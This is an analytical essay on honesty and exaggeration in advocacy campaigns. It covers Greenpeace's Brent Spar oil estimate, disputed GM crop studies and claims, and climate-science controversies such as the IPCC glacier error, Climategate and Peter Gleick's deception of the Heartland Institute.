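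Hiding the health risks of a vegan diet is probably a poor strategy even for someone who cares only about animals. Suppose that 24 of every 100 new vegans give up because of problems that good advice would have prevented. A campaign that hides the risks would then need about 132 recruits (100 ÷ 0.76) to keep as many vegans as an honest campaign keeps from 100. The honest campaign could still do worse if its warnings deterred enough people from starting, and nobody has measured how many they would deter.

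Ginny Messina, a vegan dietitian who writes as The Vegan RD, has warned other activists that exaggerated health claims do further harm. People who catch activists in one easily disproved claim about health will also doubt what they say about animals. Vegans who believe that plants cure every disease may refuse medical treatment or assume that they cannot be short of any nutrient, and some become ill and return to eating meat. Manufacturers can now make heme, which gives meat much of its flavour, and the milk protein casein without using animals, but vegans who insist that any amount of either is dangerous make these substitutes harder to sell.

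## Greenpeace, Brent Spar and the campaign against GM crops, 1995 to 2026

Greenpeace began in 1969 as a group of Canadians protesting against American nuclear tests on an Alaskan island. They warned that a test could set off an earthquake and a tidal wave. *Greenpeace*, a profile of the organisation by Pearce (1996), reports that Robert Hunter, one of the group, later admitted they had painted "a rather extravagant picture". By the 1980s its opponents were ready to check such claims, so Greenpeace hired scientists and set up a laboratory at a British university. It still made bad mistakes, including a 1994 advertisement that presented a baby with a grossly enlarged head as a victim of nuclear tests. The British advertising regulator concluded that radiation had not caused the child's condition.

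Over the next few years Greenpeace stopped Shell from sinking an oil storage buoy and helped keep GM crops out of most European fields. The public heard false claims during both campaigns.

### Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a 147-metre-tall floating tank in which Shell stored North Sea oil until a pipeline made it redundant. Shell planned to sink it in more than 2,000 metres of water northwest of Scotland, and in early 1995 it asked the British government for a licence. According to Ragnar Lofstedt, then a lecturer at the University of Surrey, the government notified other European countries and issued the licence after none replied within the 60 days allowed. *Brent Spar* (2016), Greenpeace's own history of the campaign, puts the cost of sinking the Spar at £19 million and of dismantling it on land at £41 million.

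Greenpeace activists boarded the Spar on 30 April 1995 and stayed for about three weeks, until Shell removed them. Shell began towing the buoy towards the disposal site on 10 June. By then German drivers were boycotting Shell's petrol stations. Lofstedt estimates that the stations' sales fell by 10 to 20%, while Greenpeace says 50%. Attackers firebombed two stations and shot at a third, and Greenpeace had to remind its supporters that it did not condone violence.

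On 16 June Greenpeace announced that the Spar held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil, according to the historian Claudia Hacke (2023). Shell had said there were about 100 tonnes of oily sludge. On 19 June Peter Melchett, executive director of Greenpeace UK, wrote to the board of Shell UK and gave a quantity based on Greenpeace's samples. Shell cancelled the sinking the next day, hours before it was due to take place.

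The figure was wrong because of how the activists took their samples. They lowered containers down vent pipes leading to the storage tanks, and concluded from what came up that oil filled the top 60 feet of tanks 300 feet deep. But they had not allowed for the length of the pipes, so the containers had probably picked up oil trapped in the pipes and never reached the tanks. They could not sample two other tanks because sludge blocked the pipes.

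Melchett apologised in early September. In his letter, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995), he wrote that Greenpeace had often stressed that its results were not definitive, but that he had been wrong to give Shell's board a particular quantity. The mistake had emerged in correspondence with Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian certification body that Shell had hired to make an independent inventory. DNV reported in October that the Spar contained 74 to 103 tonnes of oil, according to The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*. Greenpeace's figure was therefore at least 50 times too high, while Shell's estimate of 53 tonnes was somewhat too low.

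Shell had made one large error of its own, estimating that the buoy held fewer than 20 grams of PCBs, a group of persistent toxic chemicals. DNV thought the light fittings could contain up to eight kilograms, though it had not yet confirmed this. A former worker had said in a sworn statement, backed by Greenpeace, that toxic waste was hidden on the buoy. DNV found no sign of it. The worker kept changing his story, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995).

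Greenpeace admitted its error eleven weeks after Shell gave in, too late to affect Shell's decision. *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995) reported the admission as news on 5 September, and Melchett was apologising for a letter he had sent only a day before Shell's retreat. *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (Mösch, 2005) incorrectly puts the admission shortly before Shell's retreat, which would mean that Shell knew the figure was false when it gave in.

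### Did the false figure matter?

Greenpeace probably believed its figure. Shell hired DNV because Greenpeace had complained that nobody had checked the contents independently, and an organisation that had invented the figure would be unlikely to make that complaint. A week before the apology, Greenpeace UK's programme director, Chris Rose, denied in a newspaper article that the campaign had "conned" television companies, but nothing shows that he knew about the error at the time. The marine scientist Anthony Rice, who thought Shell had been right about the disposal, called the figure "simply a mistake" that Greenpeace had readily acknowledged.

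Rice (1996), in *The beached buoy*, accused Greenpeace of a subtler dishonesty. Greenpeace objected to dumping anything in the sea, whatever the amount of oil, but Rice thought the public had responded to frightening talk of radioactivity, heavy metals and PCBs. Huxham and Sumner (1999), in *Emotion, Science and Rationality*, partly support him. They interviewed eight leading figures in the dispute, three of whom worked for or with Greenpeace, and none thought the immediate harm to the seabed was important. One of the Greenpeace interviewees said this "was never the point". Greenpeace mainly feared a precedent, with good reason, because Shell wanted to keep the option of dumping at sea for up to 50 other installations.

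The public may have cared more about the principle of dumping at sea than Rice allowed. Two years later, Huxham and Sumner gave 350 students a short factual summary of the case, and most groups still favoured a ban on all dumping at sea. Science students were no more sympathetic to Shell than arts students were. Only the engineers leaned towards Shell, but that group had just 24 students.

The false figure also came late. Until 16 June Greenpeace had relied almost entirely on Shell's own published figures for the pollutants on board, and by then the boycott was hurting sales and several governments had turned against the plan. Shell would probably have given in anyway. But Brent Spar is still difficult to reconcile with the view that falsehood backfires, because a campaigner who had made up the same number would have gone undetected for just as long. Exposure could not undo Shell's retreat,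 so c in the break-even calculation was small.

Greenpeace lost some trust when its error was exposed. Hacke writes that it lost the faith of supporters and journalists, particularly in Britain, and quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan's view that it hurt its own image more than Shell's. Karsten Smid of Greenpeace Germany told Mösch that the group's credibility had suffered badly. The group then set up a research department and required two independent laboratories to make any measurement before it was published. The rule did not cover projections, such as Greenpeace's later estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. Pearce, however, thought the campaign had raised Greenpeace's profile despite the error.

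In 1998 the governments in the OSPAR convention, which protects the northeast Atlantic, banned the dumping of disused offshore installations, with exceptions for some structures that are very hard to remove. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)153* (2024) still traces the ban to Brent Spar. Shell had the buoy cut up and used as the base of a quay in Norway. Greenpeace's 2016 history describes the sampling but does not mention the mistake or the apology.

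### GM crops and the case against them

Breeders have long changed plants' genes by crossing varieties, or by irradiating seeds and keeping the useful mutants. Genetic modification usually means adding a chosen gene, often from another species, in a laboratory. Most GM crops on the market resist insects, tolerate a weedkiller, or do both. The insect-resistant crops carry a bacterial gene for a protein, known as Bt, that kills certain insects. With crops that tolerate a weedkiller such as glyphosate, a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers began planting both kinds widely in 1996, and Greenpeace soon protested against the first shipments to Europe.

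The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, but acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. Its committee also compared North Americans, who had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with western Europeans, who mostly had not. Food Business News reports that long-term trends in specific diseases were no different between the two groups. This comparison could miss a small effect, but it would probably reveal the kind of epidemic some campaigners predicted.

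Opponents of GM crops had better arguments than their medical ones. Patents and contracts stop farmers from saving seed, and a few companies own most of the valuable traits. In 2009, 26 American insect specialists complained to the government that these companies' contracts prevented independent research on their crops. The same National Academies study found that the price of GM seed may keep poorer farmers from using it (*Review of studies finds genetically engineered crops are safe*, 2016). A critic at Consumers Union pointed to the lack of a significant increase in yields (Pollack, *Genetically Engineered Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds*, 2016).

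The argument for precaution also had some force, since pollen from GM crops can't be recalled once it spreads. In 2000 a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals was found in American taco shells. People may also want to avoid GM food for reasons unrelated to safety, which they can do only if shops label it. None of these arguments depends on the food being poisonous, but the claims that attracted most attention were about sickness and death.

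### Pusztai's potatoes

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, was testing potatoes modified with a snowdrop gene for a protein that deters insects. In August 1998 he said on British television that rats fed the potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems, and that he would not eat such food. He had not published the experiments. The institute supported him at first, but within days it suspended him, gave a confused account of what he had tested, and barred him from talking to the press.

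The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and found flaws in its design, execution and analysis. *The Lancet* published part of it that October, over the objections of some reviewers. Each group had only six rats, which ate the diets for ten days. The GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in composition, so the snowdrop gene might not have caused the changes that Pusztai saw in the rats' guts. Even a sound result would have applied only to one experimental potato, which was not on sale.

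Pusztai seems to have been sincere. He did not oppose genetic engineering and had expected the potatoes to prove safe. His mistake was announcing a result before other scientists could examine it. Campaigners who repeated it in 1998 could not have known how weak it was, but those who kept citing it after the Royal Society's review could have. By then the controversy was also about his institute, which had silenced him and so looked as if it had something to hide. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products during 1999.

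### Farmer suicides in India

India approved Bt cotton in 2002. Campaigners, most prominently the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, said the expensive seed was driving farmers into debt and suicide. In 2008 a British newspaper called this a "GM genocide". Shiva said in 2013 that 270,000 farmers had killed themselves since Monsanto, the American company behind the seed, entered the Indian market.

The deaths were real, but the total included all farmer suicides since the mid-1990s, whatever the farmers grew, and so covered years before Bt cotton was legal. Police recorded between about 16,000 and 18,500 farmer suicides a year from 1998 to 2009. In that time, Bt cotton spread from none of India's cotton land to more than four-fifths of it. If the seed had been a main cause, suicides should have risen sharply. Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute found no such rise in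 a 2008 study and blamed debt, drought and poor access to credit. The seed may still have ruined some farmers on dry land who borrowed to buy it and then lost the crop.

Nothing suggests that Shiva disbelieved what she said. But she kept using the total as though one company had caused it, even though the figures had been available for years and their trend showed that this was an exaggeration.

### Séralini's rats

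In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen and a long-standing critic of GM crops, published a two-year feeding study in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. He and his colleagues used 200 rats, 100 of each sex, and divided each sex into ten groups of ten:

- Three groups ate different amounts of a GM maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup.
- Three groups ate the same maize after farmers had sprayed it with Roundup.
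- Three groups drank water containing different doses of Roundup.
- One control group had neither.

The team reported that up to 70% of the females in some treated groups died early, compared with 20% of the control females, a difference of seven rats to two. If diet had no effect and nine of the 20 rats in two such groups died early, at least seven of the deaths would fall in the treated group by chance about 3.5% of the time. But the study had nine treated groups of females. If the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result like this would be about 27%, and the nine treated groups of males gave further chances of finding one. In some of the male groups, fewer rats died than among the controls. This strain of rat also develops tumours very often in old age, and international guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex in a group.

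Séralini's presentation of the study is harder to excuse than its design. The paper included photographs of treated rats with huge tumours but none of a control rat, although control rats developed tumours too. Journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to sign an agreement not to show it to other scientists, so the first reports contained no independent criticism. His book and a film appeared the same month. He may well have believed that the maize was dangerous, but leaving out the control rats was selective omission, and the agreement kept reporters from finding out what was missing.

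The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study within weeks, and the journal retracted it in November 2013. The editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Séralini's supporters objected that many inconclusive papers remain in print. They also pointed out that the journal had given a new editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist, and court documents released in 2017 showed that the editor himself had a consulting contract with the company. These were legitimate complaints, but they did not answer the objection that the study used too few rats. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper in 2014 without a new review of its science. A later European study fed the same type of maize to groups of 50 rats of each sex for two years and found no harm.

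The rat study was a main reason Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012. Kenya lifted the ban in October 2022, nine years after the retraction.

### Destroying crops

In July 1999 Melchett and 27 other Greenpeace volunteers cut down part of a field of GM maize in Norfolk. They acted in daylight and waited for the police. At their trial they admitted cutting the maize but argued they had a lawful excuse, because they believed pollen was about to contaminate neighbouring crops. In April 2000 a jury acquitted them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of criminal damage that September.

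The field was part of a government programme to find out how GM crops affected wildlife. Other fields in the programme survived, and in 2003 the researchers reported that GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds, seeds and insects than conventional crops because farmers could kill weeds more thoroughly. GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. If activists had destroyed every trial, opponents would have lacked some of their best evidence.

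Activists also commonly destroyed GM crops in secret. Mark Lynas, the environmental writer who changed his mind about nuclear power, pulled up crops at night in the 1990s and apologised for it at a farming conference in Oxford in January 2013. He said he had attacked GM crops in print without doing any academic research on them, and changed his mind when he noticed that he was demanding respect for scientific evidence on climate change while ignoring it on food. His account suggests that many activists were ignorant rather than dishonest, although it is only one person's account.

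Penalties for destroying crops were usually mild. Greenpeace paid about A$280,000 after its activists destroyed an experimental wheat crop in Canberra in 2011, and two of them received suspended sentences.

### Golden Rice

In August 2013 several hundred protesters broke through a fence in the Philippine province of Camarines Sur and trampled a trial of Golden Rice. This GM rice makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children a year go blind because they lack the vitamin, and that half of them die within twelve months. Early reports described the attackers as local farmers, but officials there said organised activists had led them. The plot was one of several, so the loss to the research was small, but thousands of scientists signed a protest against the attack.

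Greenpeace had opposed Golden Rice since its invention. In 2001 the group said an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A, a harsh but arguable calculation for the first version. The figure became misleading in 2005, when scientists produced a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, which would have cut the amount to about 400 grams. The rice that eventually reached Philippine farmers contained less beta-carotene than the best laboratory plants, but its developers expected it to meet up to half of a young child's vitamin A requirement.

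Supporters of Golden Rice also deceived people. In 2008 researchers fed it to Chinese schoolchildren without telling the parents that it was genetically modified. Greenpeace exposed this in 2012. The American university involved apologised, and a journal retracted the paper reporting the study.

In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered the campaign a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice, which was not yet ready. Greenpeace was partly right, since early varieties had yielded poorly and breeders were still working on them. But years of opposition had made regulators slower and trials more expensive.

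The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They assumed the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s, before the improved version existed, so their figure is better read as an upper limit than as a measure of the harm campaigners caused.

The Philippines approved commercial planting of Golden Rice in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permits for the rice and for a GM aubergine, after Greenpeace and a farmers' network went to court. The judges said that scientists disagreed about the crops' safety and that the constitutional right to a healthy environment called for precaution. Opponents had to show only that there was doubt, not that the rice was harmful, so a few dissenting studies carried great weight.

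### European rules, 1998 to 2026

European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. They resumed in 2004 with strict labelling rules, but almost all the approvals were for imports. Farmers in the European Union (EU) grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without showing a health risk, and more than half banned it in all or part of their territory. European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it is dangerous.

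In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to new rules for plants made with techniques such as gene editing, according to its announcement, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). These techniques can alter a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving a gene from another species. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants once regulators have verified them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need risk assessment and authorisation under the old rules. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify for the easier route, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

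*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that limits on organic farming remain and that there is no similar route for animals. Opponents said Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and breeders (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). They lost this vote, but the old restrictions still apply to the crops they fought in the 1990s.

### Why false claims cost this movement so little

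European shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, because the first crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. A shopper who heard a doubtful warning therefore had no reason to take even a small risk. Supermarkets could replace the ingredients cheaply, and once they had, none wanted to be the first to bring them back. They were already making these decisions when the Royal Society criticised Pusztai's work. The people who might have gained most from Golden Rice lived far away and had no part in the decisions.

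The campaign also began just after the British government's worst failure on food safety. Ministers had assured the public for years that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, but in March 1996 they admitted that the beef had probably killed people. Official assurances about GM food sounded similar. Monsanto was also unpopular, and its involvement with journals and scientists made even accurate corrections look as if the company had paid for them.

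Approval systems also helped the campaign because a company had to show that its crop was safe, so a weak study could delay approval merely by raising a question. Correcting the study took years, as in Kenya, and the correction did not automatically bring the crop back.

Exposure also did limited damage to the large campaign groups. Pusztai and Séralini did not work for them, so the groups could drop a discredited study and return to their arguments about corporate power and consumer choice. General warnings about a technology also gave companies little to sue over, whereas accusations about a particular pipeline project later contributed to a very large American verdict against Greenpeace. The movement lost the respect of many scientists, and Lynas became one of its best-known critics. But it needed scientists' approval less than the early campaigners against the bomb had, because it could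 win by persuading shoppers and supermarkets to hold off on GM food.

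## Honesty disputes in climate science and campaigning, 1989 to 2026

Campaigners against fossil fuels need scientists' support more than opponents of GM crops did, because nobody can see carbon dioxide or feel a one-degree rise in temperature over a century. Most people who accept the danger rely on experts' judgment, so opponents of climate policy have often attacked the experts' honesty.

### Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind"

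In October 1989 *Discover* magazine printed an interview with the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who had earlier helped to scale down predictions of nuclear winter. He said that as a scientist he had promised the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but as a human being he also wanted to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, with simplified statements and "little mention of any doubts". He called the conflict a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

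Critics usually left out that last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reprints a version from the *Detroit News* that also removed the caveats and the "double ethical bind", so Schneider seemed to offer scientists a free choice between effectiveness and honesty. Loder's *Sorry Stephen* (2010) reproduces *The Economist*'s version, which began after Schneider's promise to tell the whole truth. In a newsletter for physicists in 1996, the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake only after the issue had gone to print.

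In his reply, Schneider (1996) said he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for either the caveats or the full range of dangers. He proposed that scientists find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can look them up. He also wanted them to separate the scientific question of how likely an outcome is from the question of what to do about it, which depends on values.

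Several of ClimateSight's readers thought the full quotation was hardly better than the cut one. They had a point, because "little mention of any doubts" describes selective omission, even if Schneider regretted the need for it. How misleading this is depends on which doubts a scientist omits. Leaving out the margin of error around a central estimate misleads listeners only a little. It is much more misleading not to tell them that a scenario is the worst case, as Carl Sagan's readers in *Parade* were not told. Schneider's first solution deals with this problem, but his second helps only the few people who go on to read the book.

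### How the IPCC checks its reports

Schneider told readers who wanted a balanced account to consult the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Scientists from many countries write the panel's reports, which run to thousands of pages and assess published research instead of presenting new research.

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), outside experts review the first draft of a report, and both experts and governments review the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors ignored. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

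Authors must also use fixed terms for uncertainty. In the 2007 assessment, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66% and "very unlikely" below 10%. These terms are weaker than they may sound. If the panel calls 100 outcomes "likely", about a third could fail to happen even if no author made a mistake.

Anyone can report a suspected error to the IPCC. According to IPCC (2024), the procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Senior scientists on the panel decide by consensus whether to publish a correction. If they cannot agree, the chair appoints at least three experts who did not help draft the disputed material.

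The panel adopted this procedure in May 2011, after an embarrassing mistake had led it and the United Nations to ask for an outside review. *Climate change assessments* (2010), the review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, found the system basically sound but not fully independent, because the people in charge of each report also chose its review editors. It also cited a Dutch government agency's finding that the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change emphasized harm more than the full report did. Governments had agreed to that emphasis, so people who read only the summary got a somewhat darker picture than the full report gave.

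### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The chapter on Asia in the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. The next sentence contradicted this by forecasting that their area would shrink by 80% by the same year, from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. The glaciers actually covered about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of the area forecast to remain.

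Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced the passage to a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which it follows almost word for word. The magazine had taken the area figures from a Russian glaciologist, who was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. The IPCC chapter also reproduced the magazine's table, including an arithmetic error. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, but somebody had divided by 21 and got 135 metres a year instead of 23. The chapter credited a report by the conservation group WWF that does not contain the area figures, and cited neither the magazine nor the glaciologist.

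The six experts who reviewed the first draft of this section of the chapter made no critical comments on it. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed the contradiction between the two sentences. Another suggested papers showing that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of them. They left the passage almost unchanged. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist, says he also warned the panel in 2006.

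The Indian government objected to the same claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference, and the authors removed it. Review therefore corrected the summary, which ministers were most likely to read, but not the chapter. Part of the passage also remained in a technical summary.

The panel's response made matters worse. When an Indian government report questioned how fast the glaciers were melting, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science" (Scientific American, *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*). On 20 January 2010, the panel called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and said it regretted that the authors had not followed its rules (IPCC 2010). *Himalayan glaciers*, published by Skeptical Science, a website that usually defends climate scientists, complains that the panel took more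 than a month to respond and never explicitly retracted the claim.

Most of the evidence points to carelessness. A British newspaper quoted Murari Lal, a lead author of the chapter, as saying that they had included the date to put pressure on politicians. That would have been deceptive if they doubted the date, but Lal denied saying it. An author who set out to deceive would also probably not have contradicted himself in the chapter's next sentence. The glaciers are shrinking, but a 2019 regional assessment projected that they would lose between one-third and two-thirds of their ice by 2100, depending on emissions.

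### The stolen emails

In November 2009, shortly before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty, somebody published about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. British police later concluded that an outsider had broken into the university's computers, but they never identified the culprit.

In the most quoted email, written in 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, said he had used a colleague's "trick" of adding real temperatures to a graph "to hide the decline". The decline was in some of the temperature estimates made from the growth rings of old trees, which scientists use for periods before there were thermometers. Tree-ring estimates matched thermometer readings well until about 1960, but after that some showed cooling while thermometers showed warming. Jones removed the falling part of the tree-ring line and replaced it with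 thermometer readings, as The Independent's *Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest* explains. He said that by "trick" he had meant only the best way of dealing with something, according to WeatherWatch's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty*.

The replacement gave a truer picture of recent temperatures but hid a reason to doubt the older ones. If tree rings failed to record the warmth of the late twentieth century, they might also have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages. The scientists had discussed this problem openly in journals, but the graph appeared on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, whose readers could not see that the line switched from one kind of evidence to another.

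In another email the American scientist Kevin Trenberth called it a "travesty" that researchers could not account for a recent lack of warming. He meant that instruments could not track where the extra heat was going, a problem he had already described in print, but critics read the email as a private admission that warming had stopped. Jones had also promised to keep two papers he thought poor out of the next IPCC report, even if he had to redefine peer review. The finished report cited both, so the panel's large writing teams seem to have prevented him from excluding them.

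A parliamentary committee and two panels set up by the university investigated in 2010. The fullest inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, found the scientists' honesty and rigour "not in doubt", and found nothing to undermine the IPCC's conclusions. But it judged the 1999 graph misleading because Jones had not made clear what he had done. According to The Independent, inquiry member Geoffrey Boulton said Jones had not meant to mislead, since the document explained the method elsewhere. The inquiry also criticised the unit for resisting requests for data and found signs that people might have deleted emails to keep them from future requesters. Deleting emails for that reason would have been worse than the "trick", because it would have hidden evidence from people with a legal right to ask for it.

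In *Climategate Inquiries*, published by an organisation opposed to most climate policy, Montford objected that the investigations were hurried and too close to the people they were examining. The university had commissioned two of the inquiries, so the objection was reasonable. But the Russell team also downloaded temperature data from the original sources, calculated the trend itself and got much the same result as the unit. In 2011 the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature record and took some of his funding from a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch, repeated the exercise with far more weather stations. He also found that the unit's warming trend was right.

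Surveys differ on how much trust the scientists lost. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2012) compared American surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that the emails had reduced both belief in global warming and trust in scientists, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72% of Americans had at least moderate trust in environmental scientists in 2006 and 74% in 2020. In the group's June 2010 survey, about a third of the public remembered hearing of the emails, but 71% of them could not recall any details. So roughly one American in ten knew anything specific, and 9% thought the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

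The two results are compatible if the damage was temporary or confined to people who were already suspicious. Those people included many Republican voters, whose representatives could block legislation, so a small average effect might still have mattered. There is little sign that the emails decided anything at Copenhagen, where the main disputes were over money and which countries had to cut their emissions.

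### Peter Gleick and the Heartland Institute

Peter Gleick, an expert on water and climate, ran the Pacific Institute, a research group in California. In early 2012 he received an anonymous memo that seemed to set out the climate strategy of the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. The memo mentioned keeping Gleick out of prominent publications. To find out whether it was genuine, he wrote to Heartland under the name of one of its board members, and its staff emailed him their budget and fundraising plan. He then anonymously sent the memo and everything Heartland had given him to journalists and bloggers.

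Bloggers already suspected Gleick when he confessed on 20 February to a "serious lapse" of judgement and ethics (Gleick, 2012). He said frustration with well-funded attacks on climate scientists had blinded him, but insisted that he had altered nothing. Heartland confirmed that it had sent most of the documents but called the memo a forgery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Peter Gleick admits he lied to get climate documents* (2012). Nobody has established who wrote the memo.

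Gleick had chaired a task force on scientific ethics for the American Geophysical Union, the main society of American earth scientists, until he resigned four days before the confession, giving "personal, private reasons". The day after the confession, the union's president called his conduct inconsistent with its values (AGU 2012). In Legal Planet's *Peter Gleick, the Heartland Institute, and Scientific Ethics* (2012), an environmental law scholar described the conduct as "shockingly unethical" but agreed with the ethicist Dale Jamieson that it was a fairly small breach beside what the other side had been doing. The headline of Common Dreams' *Deception Aside, Scientist Who Leaked Heartland Docs Called 'Hero'* (2012) indicates that some activists were more enthusiastic.

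His career recovered quickly. In June, the Pacific Institute (2012) announced that an outside lawyer's review had supported his account and that he would return as president. Suzanne Goldenberg of the *Guardian* reported that the institute did not publish the findings. He was never charged with a crime, and in 2018 he won a Carl Sagan prize for explaining science to the public.

The documents revealed some of Heartland's donors and a plan to write school lessons that cast doubt on climate science. The General Motors Foundation then ended its support of $15,000 a year, according to Climate Central. Three months later Heartland did itself much greater damage with a billboard showing the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, beside the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" The companies that left in that period had supplied more than 15% of its budget, which DeSmog's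 *Corporate Exodus From Heartland Institute Continues As USAA and Insurers Bail* (2012) put at $4.6 million. Their support was therefore worth at least $690,000, or 46 times the General Motors grant. State Farm, one of the largest donors, gave the billboard as its reason for leaving, according to Kuipers's *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012). The leak probably contributed to the departures, because campaigners now knew which companies to press.

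Gleick's lie resembles those of undercover investigators in slaughterhouses. Unlike those investigators, who know where their footage came from, Gleick passed on a memo whose author he could not identify. He sent it with documents that were certainly genuine, and the dispute over the memo distracted attention from them.

### Do climate scientists exaggerate or understate?

The glacier claim was an overstatement, but the historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists more often understate climate change. They compared past assessments with later observations and found that scientists had tended to underestimate changes such as sea-level rise. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they demand stronger evidence for a dramatic result than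 for a mild one.

In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It said it had left out possible faster flow from the ice sheets because nobody could model it well, but many people who saw only the numbers took 59 centimetres for the worst case. By 2021 its likely range was about 28 to 101 centimetres. A city that had built its sea walls for a 59-centimetre rise would not have been protected against the upper part of that range.

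However, Brysse and colleagues chose their cases, and global temperature fits the pattern less well. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and found that ten had matched it. The number rose to 14 after they accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

Some researchers have also exaggerated. Many studies relied on a scenario called RCP8.5, published in 2011, in which coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. Papers and press releases often described it as "business as usual", although coal use was no longer growing nearly that fast. In 2020 Hausfather and another climate scientist, Glen Peters, criticised this in *Nature* and asked colleagues to present the scenario as an unlikely worst case.

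Campaigners have made stronger claims than scientists. In 2007 an English judge found nine errors in Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. One was the implication that the sea might soon rise by six metres, when such a rise would take thousands of years. He considered the film broadly accurate and allowed schools to show it with guidance notes. Scientists later corrected some of Extinction Rebellion's claims about mass death.

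### Do frightening messages backfire?

An exaggeration is useful only if fear makes people act. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They thought a terrifying forecast, in which innocent children suffer for what others have done, would threaten some people's belief that the world is just, and that these people would doubt the forecast to protect that belief.

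In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley students answered questions about their belief in a just world and their scepticism about global warming. Later, half of them read an article that ended with catastrophe, and half read one that ended with possible solutions. Both articles began with the same IPCC findings. Students who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical, while those who read the catastrophic one became more sceptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world.

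The second experiment used 45 volunteers from 30 American cities. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "justice always prevails", to bring that belief to mind, and then everyone watched frightening videos about global warming. Afterwards, the people who had unscrambled the sentences about justice were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the others.

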